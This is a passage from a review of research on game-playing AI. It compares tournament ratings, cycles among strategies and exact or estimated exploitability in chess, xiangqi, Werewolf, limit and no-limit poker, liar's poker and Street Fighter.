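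They also used the tables to simulate training. A simple algorithm started with a small population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all nine games. Populations above a certain size reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment, though "strongest" here means strongest in the table. These results help explain why training against a single opponent can stall.

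### Human records of chess and xiangqi

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used human games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* because search programs may have different weaknesses from people. They cite earlier work in which Stockfish, a leading chess program, imitated weak human players poorly even when researchers limited its search depth to match their strength. They collected over one billion game records from two online platforms, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. To give each month equal weight, they sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month, or 1.44 million a year.

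Sanjaya and colleagues measured cycling at different Elo levels by cluster size and by the number of three-player cycles. Both measures peaked between about 1300 and 1700, where most players were rated, and declined towards higher and lower ratings. They suggest that cycling makes it harder for players at this level to improve, and recommend learning a wider range of openings, but the overlap between the peaks does not show that one causes the other.

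Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found a similar pattern in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They divided players into rating bands, treated each band as a single player, and tabulated the average result between each pair of bands. For pairs with no games in the data, they used the score that Elo predicts.

This procedure could produce some of the spinning-top shape by itself. Elo predictions can't form a cycle. If few people have very high or very low ratings, more entries at the ends are likely to be predictions, and cycles will be rarer there. In the middle, the entries come from real games, and chance can create apparent cycles between bands of similar strength.

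Rating bands can also hide cycles. If three players have equal ratings and one always throws rock, another paper and the third scissors, they fall in the same band and the table doesn't show their cycle. Hamilton and colleagues proved that whenever there are cycles, ratings depend on who plays whom, which makes them an imperfect measure of skill.

Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three versions of a xiangqi program trained with AlphaZero's method. The first beat the second in 62% of games, the second beat the third in 54%, and the third beat the first in 63%. (The text names the second program as the winner of the last pairing, evidently by mistake.) Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about five percentage points, so the 54% result, and therefore the cycle, could easily be luck.

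Li and colleagues' program, JiangJun, trains against a weighted population of earlier versions to avoid such cycles. It won 99.41% of its games against people on the WeChat platform. An opponent trained specifically to beat it won 8.41% of its games, while a similar opponent won 25.53% against the AlphaZero program. They take the lower figure as a sign that JiangJun is closer to optimal play. However, a copy of JiangJun would score 50% against JiangJun over games with sides switched, and a true best response must score at least as well. Unless most of the other games were draws, the trained opponent fell well short of a best response, so its results are weak evidence of how exploitable JiangJun is.

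### No cycle among eight language models

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which language models compete in chess, poker and Werewolf. Its cycle analysis covers only Werewolf, where it found a clean order among the models. Werewolf is an eight-player game of discussion and deception in which two players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them and vote them out.

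Eight models played 31,472 games. Whenever two models played in the same game, the researchers counted a win for the one with the better result. They then treated the model with more wins over the other as the winner of that pair. The pairwise results contained no cycles, and three ranking methods, including Elo, put the models in the same order. If the winner of each pair had been chosen at random, 14 of the 56 possible groups of three models would have formed cycles on average.

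When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, they found an average of 0.047 cycles in samples as large as the full dataset and 2.048 in samples of only 1,000 games. Most of the cycles in the smaller samples were therefore noise. The same problem can affect any table with few games per pairing, because three equally strong players will appear to form a cycle by chance about a quarter of the time.

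The result is still weak evidence about the worst case in a two-player game, because no one trained a model to exploit the leader. A "win" over another model in Werewolf also depends on six other players and everyone's roles, so the comparison averages over many different situations.

In the study's two-player poker matches, ten models played 20,000 hands per pairing. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, losing about 95 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands. Yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which finished eighth and sixth. Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings but came third overall because it won heavily against some opponents, including GPT-5 mini. Upsets like these can happen without a cycle, but they show how much a model's total can depend on a few pairings.

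### What a table of strong players leaves out

*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) distinguishes between transitivity on a particular set of options and transitivity of the rules that compare them. Rules that allow cycles may produce none on a particular set. For example, a rock-paper-scissors tournament between only "always rock" and "always paper" has no cycle.

The same thing can happen at the top of a much larger table. Suppose a specialist joins the five players from the clustering example. The specialist beats the champion every time and loses to everyone else.

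| | Without the specialist | With the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Champion's record | 4 wins, 0 losses | 4 wins, 1 loss |
| First cluster | Champion | Champion, A, B, C, specialist |
| Second cluster | A, B, C | Novice |
| Third cluster | Novice | None |
| Three-player cycles | 1 | 5 |

Adding the specialist turns the narrow top of the table into its widest part, even though the champion's strategy is the same in both columns. In the new equilibrium, the champion and the specialist each have a weight of one third, and A, B and C share the remaining third. The specialist wins only one game in five, which ties it with the novice for the worst record of the six, so a researcher who selects players for overall strength would leave it out.

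The hypothesis is about how much cycling there is among strategies of similar strength, whereas a player's exploitability depends on whichever opponent does best against it, regardless of that opponent's strength against others. A player can be in no cycles with its peers and still lose every game to a specialist that is much weaker overall. Even in a game with no cycles, a player could be easy to exploit, because everyone except the best player would lose to someone stronger.

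More samples help only if the missing strategies are reasonably common. If one strategy in 10,000 beats the champion, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all such strategies about 90% of the time. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that even tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 strategies that behave differently. Their agents were far from a random sample of these. Nearly all used a search method to pursue either a win or a loss, so strange strategies with a single useful trick were less likely to appear.

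Finding a cycle that includes the strongest player is more informative than finding none, because the cycle includes an opponent who beats that player. A table without such a cycle shows only that the opponents chosen for the table don't form one with that player.

Czarnecki and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to beat a given set of agents may find a very weak strategy that does so but does not arise in ordinary play. They mention exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. The weak Go programs that beat a superhuman one were also trained against a particular opponent, and a table of results between generally strong players would probably not have included them.

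## Exact worst-case calculations in limit poker and small games

In a small enough game, researchers can calculate the best response to a strategy without relying on tournament opponents to find it. The best-documented case is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Researchers have competition results, results of matches against people and exact exploitability figures for its leading programs, so they can directly compare how the programs did against actual opponents with how they would do against the worst possible one.

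### Limit hold'em and the folding yardstick

Each player receives two private cards, and five public cards appear over four betting rounds. The rules fix bet sizes and limit the number of raises, so a player never has more than three options: fold, call or raise. In *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues count 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, treating situations that look the same to the player who has to act as one.

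Researchers measure results in mbb/h, thousandths of a big blind per hand (some papers write mb/g or mbb/g). Before the deal, one player puts in the big blind and the other puts in a small blind of half that size. A player who always folds therefore loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750 mbb/h. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) reports that professionals think a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/h.

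Some simple strategies are even more exploitable than always folding. The same paper gives 1,163 mbb/h for always calling and 3,698 for always raising.

### Calculating a best response

The calculation assumes an opponent who knows the program's strategy completely but cannot see its cards. Suppose the pot holds 2 units and the program bets 1 more in the last round. The opponent's hand beats the program's weak hands and loses to its strong ones, and before the bet both kinds were equally likely. If the program bets all its strong hands and half its weak ones, these cases have weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Calling wins 3 units against a weak hand and costs 1 against a strong one, so compared with folding it is worth

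0.25 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25

The best response is to call every time. If the program bets only a tenth of its weak hands, the same sum comes to −0.35, so the best response is to fold every time. Calling and folding are equally good for the opponent only when the program bets exactly a third of its weak hands.

A computer does this for every situation, working backwards from the end of the hand. Where the opponent acts, it keeps the action with the highest value. Where the program acts or the dealer turns over a card, it averages the values of the possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities. The result at the start of the hand is what a best response wins on average from one seat. Players alternate seats, so the value of the game over both seats is zero, and the program's exploitability is the average of the results from the two seats.

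Johanson and colleagues estimated that visiting every state of limit hold'em once would take ten years at three billion states per second. They found four ways to save time:

- The program can't see its opponent's cards, so it acts the same way whichever of up to 1,326 possible hands the opponent holds. The computer looks up the program's probabilities once and reuses them for all these hands, which made the calculation an estimated 110 times faster.
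- Sorting the hands by strength makes it unnecessary to compare every pair of hands at the end, and speeds up that step 7.7 times.
- Many deals differ only in their suits. Merging them makes the tree of public events 21.5 times smaller.
- After the first betting round, the game splits into 24,570 independent parts, which separate processors can handle.

Each part took about 4.5 minutes, and all the parts together took 76 days of processor time. With 72 processors, the whole calculation took just over a day. It uses no sampling, so the result is exact apart from rounding.

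### Competition winners with high exploitability

With the developers' cooperation, Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The competition ranked programs by "total bankroll", which added up winnings against all opponents, and by "instant run-off", which repeatedly eliminated the weakest program. The placings below come from the University of Alberta (2010), whose researchers entered the two Hyperborean programs.

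| Program | Placing | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 3rd, run-off | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 2nd, bankroll | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | 2nd, run-off | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 1st, run-off | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | Not in the top three | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | 1st, bankroll | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | Not in the top three | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

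Littlerock ranked last on both measures, but neither winner was the least exploitable program. Rockhopper won the run-off and narrowly beat Hyperborean.IRO, although it was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO won the bankroll event, although it was more than half as exploitable as always folding. PULPO never randomises, and according to Johanson and colleagues, its strategy trades higher exploitability for larger winnings against weak opponents.

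A narrow defeat also gives only a weak lower bound on exploitability. GGValuta's loss to Rockhopper implies that its exploitability is at least about 7 mbb/h, but the true figure is 237 mbb/h.

The five component strategies of Polaris, the University of Alberta program that narrowly beat professionals in 2008, were similarly exploitable, at 227 to 264 mbb/h. Against a perfectly chosen opponent, even the best of them would lose more than four times the 50 mbb/h that a professional aims to win. These figures do not describe Polaris as a whole. The University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine* explains that the program identified a human opponent's style and switched strategies to counter it. A person facing Polaris would not have known which component was in use, let alone its exact probabilities.

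### Errors from simplifying the game

All the competition programs in the table except PULPO were attempts to approximate an equilibrium. Limit hold'em was too large to solve with the methods of the time, so developers solved a smaller version, called an abstraction, and used its solution in the real game. They typically grouped hands and made the program treat all the hands in a group alike. The larger of the abstractions behind Polaris had 266 million decision points, compared with 13.8 trillion in the full game even after merging equivalent ones.

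An equilibrium strategy for the abstraction is unexploitable within it because the opponent must group hands too. If a group contains one hand that should call a bet and another that should fold, the program must call equally often with both, and an opponent who distinguishes between them can exploit this. Programs built on similar groupings are likely to miss this opportunity, so a tournament between them may not reveal the error.

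When Johanson and colleagues tested four ways of grouping hands in limit hold'em, larger, more detailed abstractions consistently produced less exploitable strategies. In earlier experiments with a toy poker game, however, refining an abstraction could make the resulting strategy far more exploitable.

Solving an abstraction more precisely did not always make the strategy less exploitable in the full game. During training, exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then rose slowly, while exploitability in the abstraction continued to fall. The researchers compare this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. They also found that a strategy trained with a 7% bonus for winning was slightly less exploitable in the full game than the abstraction's own equilibrium (261 versus 267 mbb/h). They suggest that the bonus may mask some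 of the errors caused by grouping.

### Cepheus and "essentially solved"

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced a strategy for the full game, computed without grouping hands that play differently. Their program, Cepheus, used a self-play method called CFR+. At each decision point, it keeps a running total for each action, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than the strategy it was using. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their totals. CFR+ never lets a total fall below zero, so an action that did badly early on can return as soon as it proves useful.

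The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines and used 900 core-years. Bowling and colleagues then applied the 2011 best-response method to the result and found an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h. The same calculation shows that Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/h as the dealer against any opponent and loses at most 89.7 in the other seat, so the dealer's advantage under perfect play must lie between these figures. The gap of about 2 is twice the exploitability because it includes the errors from both seats.

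A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy for each side that secures the value from the starting position. Bowling and colleagues call limit hold'em "essentially weakly solved" because Cepheus comes so close that a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish it from an exact solution. They imagine a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the threshold at 95% confidence is

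$$\frac{1.64\times 5}{\sqrt{200\times 12\times 365\times 70}}\approx 0.00105\text{ big blinds}$$

or 1.05 mbb/h, which the researchers round to 1. Cepheus is just below it. A best response would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus over this lifetime, but would still have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind.

An extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports matches between Cepheus and earlier programs. Each program played Cepheus for a million hands, then replayed them with the players' cards swapped to reduce luck.

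| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 (one component) | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Cepheus is nearly perfect, yet it wins less than a tenth of what a best response would win from Polaris's component.

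Hyperborean 2009 was far more exploitable than its 2008 predecessor but lost slightly less to Cepheus, although the margins of error overlap. Its developers had solved a very detailed abstraction in separate fragments, a method that improves ordinary play but offers no worst-case guarantee. CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011 but was trained to find the strategy within it that was least exploitable in the real game. Its exploitability was almost two thirds lower than Hyperborean 2011's, but it did not do measurably better against Cepheus.

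Shorter matches would have been even less informative. A 100,000-hand match played without swapping the cards has a margin of error of 31 mbb/h, which is larger than Cepheus's lead over any program in the table.

Cepheus had low exploitability and also beat people. It won about 170 mbb/h from visitors to its website over roughly 3.6 million hands. Many of these visitors were casual players, but even the strongest fifth of those who played at least 500 hands lost 87 mbb/h.

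### Exact measurements in 2026

The calculation also works for programs that use neural networks, as many recent ones do. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes querying the trained network at every decision point, recording its probabilities as a complete strategy, and then calculating the best response over the whole game. Two other papers from 2026 used exact measurements to test whether adding components to a program makes it less exploitable.

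*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) studies programs that keep training during play, focusing on the situation they have reached. This can backfire in games with hidden information. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program throws paper slightly too often. If it searches for a better strategy while assuming its opponent also throws paper slightly too often, it will move towards a mixture of paper and scissors, which an opponent can exploit by throwing scissors.

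One safeguard, the resolving gadget, changes the game that the program solves during search by letting the imagined opponent either play on from the current situation or take a fixed payoff based on the original strategy. If the program solves this modified game exactly, with the right payoffs, its new strategy is no more exploitable than the original.

Kubicek and colleagues tested this safeguard and three other techniques in a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, in Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck, and in Battleship on a 2 × 2 board. For each game, they took starting strategies from the beginning, middle and end of training. All four techniques made highly exploitable starting strategies less exploitable. But when they started from the strongest strategies in Goofspiel and Leduc, the resolving gadget slightly increased exploitability. They suspect that the search had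 too little time to reach an equilibrium and that its estimates were noisy, which would mean the guarantee did not apply.

In larger games, the researchers could measure only head-to-head results. An agent that used search during play won over 80% of games against an opponent without search in a larger version of Battleship, but it is unknown whether search also lowered exploitability there.

Li and colleagues had a language model write and revise game-playing code, keeping versions that scored well against a series of opponents. They then calculated exploitability in three-card Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. The resulting search method was less exploitable than a standard one. In Leduc, it did better with 100 simulated continuations per move than the standard method did with 1,000.

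Adding an evolved module that guesses the opponent's hidden cards or dice from their actions instead raised exploitability, from 0.907 to 1.207 in Leduc (about 33%) and from 0.475 to 0.570 in Liar's Dice (about 20%). Such guesses can help against an opponent whose actions are informative, but a best-responding opponent can choose actions that make the guesses wrong.

### Where exact calculation stops

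An exact calculation gives both an upper and a lower limit on a strategy's losses, which no number of matches can do, but it does not measure how hard the exploit is to find. Johanson and colleagues calculated that the least exploitable program they had measured could lose 135 mbb/h, but they thought an opponent without full knowledge of the program was unlikely to win that much.

The calculation also needs the probabilities of the program's actions throughout the game, which are impractical to collect if the program acts slowly. For this reason, Bowling and colleagues could not calculate the exploitability of PsOpti4, a limit hold'em program from 2003.

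Size is the greater obstacle, as the no-limit version used in the annual competition has more than 10^160 decision points, according to Lisý and Bowling (2016) in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. Even tiny boards can be difficult when moves are hidden. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures exploitability exactly in a version of Hex whose players cannot see each other's stones, but its computing budget allowed boards no larger than 3 × 3. The savings in limit hold'em depend on both players seeing every bet and every public card, and almost nothing is public in this version of Hex.

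Findings from such small games may not carry over to large ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out that in the smallest benchmarks, a program meets the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn precise probabilities for them. In a large game, it has to play well in a vast number of situations it never met in training. For games too large for exact calculation, *NashPG* (2025) trains a new opponent against the fixed program and uses the opponent's winnings to estimate the program's exploitability.

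## Lower bounds on exploitability in games too large to solve

When a game is too large for an exact calculation, researchers can still show that a strategy is exploitable by finding an opponent that beats it. Exploitability is a maximum over all legal opponents, so it is at least as large as what any one of them wins above the value of the game:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)\;\ge\;u(\sigma,\pi)-v\qquad\text{for every legal }\sigma$$

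In two-player poker with alternating seats, $v$ is zero, so the bound is simply the opponent's average winnings.

If an opponent wins 500 mbb/h (thousandths of a big blind per hand) against a strategy, the strategy's exploitability is at least 500 mbb/h, apart from sampling error. A loss by the opponent doesn't show that exploitability is low. Lower bounds also can't establish which of two programs is more exploitable, since the one with the smaller bound may have a larger weakness that nobody has found.

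### Local Best Response

Lisý and Bowling designed Local Best Response (LBR) to find such bounds quickly in no-limit Texas hold'em, where players can bet any number of their remaining chips. LBR plays ordinary hands against a program, and its average winnings are the bound. It has access to the probability that the program takes each action with each possible hand, and it chooses its own actions in four steps:

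1. LBR tracks the probability of each hand the program might hold. Given LBR's own two cards, there are 1,225 possibilities, all equally likely at first. Whenever the program acts, LBR multiplies each hand's probability by how often the program takes that action with that hand, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is Bayes' rule.
2. It calculates its chance of winning against these hands if nobody bets again, going through every way the remaining public cards could fall.
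3. It calculates the value of calling and of each bet it is allowed to make, looking only one action ahead. It assumes that the program will either fold immediately or check and call for the rest of the hand.
4. It picks the action with the highest value, or folds if no action has a positive value.

If the pot holds $P$ chips, calling costs $c$ and the chance of winning is $p$, then a call is worth $pP-(1-p)c$. A raise of $a$ chips is worth

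$$fP+(1-f)\bigl[p'(P+a)-(1-p')(c+a)\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the probability that the program folds and $p'$ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold.

For example, suppose that the pot holds 10 chips in the last round and the program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. LBR's hand beats the weak ones and loses to the strong ones. The program checks 20% of its strong hands and 80% of its weak ones. After a check, the two kinds of hand have weights of 0.1 and 0.4, so LBR's chance of winning is now 80%, and checking as well is worth 8 chips. Now suppose that the program would fold half its weak hands, and no strong ones, if LBR bet 10. It would fold 40% of the time, and LBR would win two thirds of the remaining hands. The bet is worth

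0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 10) = 10

so LBR bets.

Because LBR ignores later betting, it can miss much more profitable strategies. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a player that always calls, with 200 big blinds per player. The best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything with any hand that is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 when it could bet in every round, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, even though later cards could still lower that chance. It won 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and nothing when it could only fold or call.

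### Competition programs and the cost of folding

The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were Baby Tartanian8, Slumbot and Act1. The margin in each match between them was less than 24 mbb/h. Lisý and Bowling used LBR to test Slumbot, Act1 and two older programs from the University of Alberta. They did not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk limit.

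The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h, with margins of error between 47 and 152. Where LBR could bet only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the earlier rounds.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
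| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

With 97.5% confidence, each of these programs was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, so a worst-case opponent would win over four times as much from any of the programs. This weakness was not apparent from the competition results. A match between two of the top three programs would have produced a lower bound of at most 24 mbb/h, less than a hundredth of what LBR won from either Slumbot or Act1.

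Act1 had the smallest lower bound of the four. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 3,302 mbb/h from Act1 and 3,763 from Slumbot. With fewer sizes, it won 4,020 from Slumbot. Yet Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition. Lisý and Bowling take this as a sign that direct matches are a poor guide to exploitability, as in limit hold'em. The reversal is not clear-cut, however, because the LBR results are only lower bounds and the match was close. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that the two programs were statistically indistinguishable in direct play.

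Grouping hands was a major source of weakness, as in limit hold'em. The programs' simplified games also allowed only a few bet sizes, but these almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets. LBR won thousands of mbb/h using only those two sizes, so unfamiliar bet sizes cannot explain most of the losses.

### Failures of the method

More options sometimes made LBR's results worse. Against Hyperborean 2014, LBR won 721 mbb/h without making any bets, but only 574 when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round. Its large early bets made Hyperborean fold before much money was in the pot. When LBR had to wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 4,675. Timbers and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because an opponent with more options can always ignore the extra ones.

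Lisý and Bowling also report a case in which LBR failed completely. They tested Full Cards, a large program that did not group hands but considered only folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, with 100 big blinds per player. LBR lost 536 mbb/h when limited to the same actions. An exact best response in this restricted game wins 90 mbb/h, so LBR missed an exploit that existed.

In the real game, the program was far more exploitable. An opponent can bet amounts that Full Cards does not include, and the program must then treat each one as a similar amount that it does include, a step called translation. With 56 bet sizes available in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403 mbb/h. With only the minimum bet, bets of two, four or eight times the pot, and all-in, it still won 1,849. Randomising the translation helped the program a little, but LBR still won about 1,981.

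Anyone who had seen only the first test might have concluded that Full Cards was close to unexploitable.

### DeepStack

DeepStack, a no-limit hold'em program that Moravčík and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids translation. It computes a new strategy from the actual situation each time it acts, instead of storing one for a simplified game. It searches a limited number of actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the value of what comes later.

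Moravčík and colleagues proved that this method's exploitability is less than $k_1\epsilon+k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the networks' error, $T$ is the number of solving steps, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants for the game. However, DeepStack considers only a few of its possible bets when looking ahead so that it can play at a reasonable speed. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore no longer holds.

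In 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, DeepStack won 492 mbb/h, or 486 ± 40 after a statistical correction for luck. Eleven players completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack with LBR. The table compares LBR's winnings against DeepStack and Full Cards, in mbb/h.

| LBR's options | Full Cards | DeepStack |
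|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes, second round only | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

In the first row, the two programs look equally good, although Full Cards has an exploitability of at least about 2,400 mbb/h. The lower two rows are better evidence for DeepStack because they use the unfamiliar bets that exposed Full Cards. They suggest DeepStack does not share that weakness, but they do not put an upper limit on its exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues say the experiments do not prove DeepStack flawless, but conclude that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search than the one that exploited the earlier programs.

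An ordinary match showed that a later reimplementation of DeepStack was exploitable, which LBR had failed to show. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) reports that the reimplementation won 536 ± 68 mbb/h against LBR, slightly more than the original's 428, but lost 63 ± 40 mbb/h to Slumbot, which had by then won the 2018 competition. Slumbot's 2016 version had lost thousands of mbb/h to LBR. LBR adapts its play to each program's probabilities, so the apparent cycle in these results is not a cycle among fixed strategies.

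### Learned exploiters and failed searches

LBR's estimates depend on rules designed for poker. A more general approach is to train an agent against the fixed program, as in the Pokémon experiments. The trained agent's winnings are still a lower bound, because training may stop before it finds a best response. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit hold'em, includes both methods.

Timbers and colleagues compared the two methods on simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against a player that acts at random, their learned opponent won 99% of what a best response would win, while LBR won only 65%. Against a player that always calls, LBR won 99% and the learned opponent 69%, because LBR's assumption about future play was exactly right for that player. (The paper's text calls this game no-limit hold'em, but its table lists limit, and the exact values match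 limit hold'em.) Researchers who use both methods can keep the larger bound, since both are valid.

In chess, a learned exploiter failed against a program that still had plenty of room to improve. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero and saved copies during training. Their exploiter learned to beat the copy from 50,000 training steps, but not those from 100,000 or more. Yet even with search, the finished program could beat Stockfish only up to level 5, so stronger versions of Stockfish were obvious candidates to beat it. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter won too few games early on to learn which moves helped. The weak Go programs that Wang and colleagues trained, by contrast, reliably beat a superhuman one.

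How much a failed search should reassure a developer depends on how likely the search was to succeed if an exploit existed. Suppose 90% of programs of a certain kind have a serious weakness, and a search finds such a weakness half the time. After one failed search, the probability that the program has a weakness is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1}\approx0.82$$

A search that finds 95% of weaknesses would lower the probability to 0.31. For a large game, nobody knows the method's success rate. Tests on strategies with known exploitability help estimate it, but a method that works on random players may fail against a strong one. Repeating a similar search also adds less evidence than the calculation implies, because every search may miss the same exploit.

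### Solly's exploitability during training

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained exploiters against Solly, a program for liar's poker. Each player holds a private set of digits, and players take turns bidding on how often some digit appears across all hands. A player must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges, the bidder may make one higher bid or have the digits counted. A correct bid wins one unit from each opponent, and a wrong bid loses one unit to each.

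Solly learned smaller versions of liar's poker by self-play, including one in which each player had three digits from 1 to 3. It played 100 hands of that version one-on-one against people who had played liar's poker for high stakes on Wall Street. It lost 4 units, with a standard error of 10, so the match showed no clear difference in strength. Against an opponent trained specifically to beat it, Solly lost 12 units per 100 hands over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 3.

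Dewey and colleagues also tracked Solly's exploitability during training in a three-player version. For each saved copy of Solly, they trained one exploiter per seat, each playing against two instances of that copy. The exploiters won about 1 unit per round against a copy from early in training and about 0.25 against later copies. The maximum is 2 units per round, for a player who wins every round with a successful bid.

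This suggests that training made Solly harder to exploit, although one player can still gain 0.25 units per round by deviating, so three copies of Solly are not in equilibrium. The score measures only this gain, not what Solly could lose to two opponents at once. Dewey and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds. A network with layers four times as large did not find a better exploit, so network size probably did not limit the result.

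### Exploiting the highest-rated Street Fighter agents

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared Elo ratings with learned exploitability in Street Fighter II, with both players controlling Ryu. Zihan Ding's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, includes the same experiments. The researchers first trained an agent against the game's hardest built-in opponent, then used five methods to train agents further against one another. Two methods trained agents only against current opponents. The other three (fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training) kept a population of earlier agents to train against.

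The researchers rated the best agents from all five methods together, then selected each method's highest-Elo agent for each side of the screen, left and right. They fixed each agent's strategy and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. An exploiter should win no more than about half its games against an equilibrium strategy.

| Training method | Elo, left | Exploiter's win rate | Elo, right | Exploiter's win rate |
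|---|---|---|---|---|
| League training | 1682 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 1503 | 0.94 ± 0.00 |
| PSRO | 1262 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 1517 | 0.88 ± 0.05 |
| Independent learning | 1082 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 1164 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Two-timescale learning | 1080 | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 919 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1150 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |

On the left side, the agent from league training is rated 603 points above the one from fictitious self-play, which gives it an expected score of about 0.97 against that agent. But an exploiter beats the league agent 94% of the time and the fictitious self-play agent 100% of the time. On the right, the highest-rated agent has the lowest exploiter win rate, 88%. The lowest-rated agent has the second lowest, 90%, which is below that of the league agent rated 584 points higher. Many of these differences are within the margins of error.

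None of the agents was superhuman. The built-in opponent was rated above most of them, at 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and well-timed low kicks. Li and colleagues conclude that none of the five methods came close to an equilibrium.

### The relationship between rating and exploitability

Rating and exploitability may still be related in these experiments. Solly became harder to exploit as it trained. In Street Fighter, exploiters won 99% of their games against the original agent, more than against nearly all the agents that had trained further. A beginner makes mistakes that many opponents can punish, and correcting them can improve both average and worst-case results, so it is reasonable to expect a trained agent to be less exploitable than a beginner. But the highest-rated agent in Street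 Fighter still lost 94% of its games to an exploiter.

The method of measurement may also make the relationship look stronger than it is. An exploiter learns from the games it wins, and at first it wins fewer against a stronger agent. If it wins too rarely to learn, as seems to have happened in chess, the measured exploitability falls even if the true exploitability stays the same. This is less of a concern for Solly, because the exploiters still made a profit against its later versions. However, every exploiter trained for the same one million steps, and those facing the later versions may have needed more.

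## Public play against Dota 2, StarCraft II and Generals.io agents

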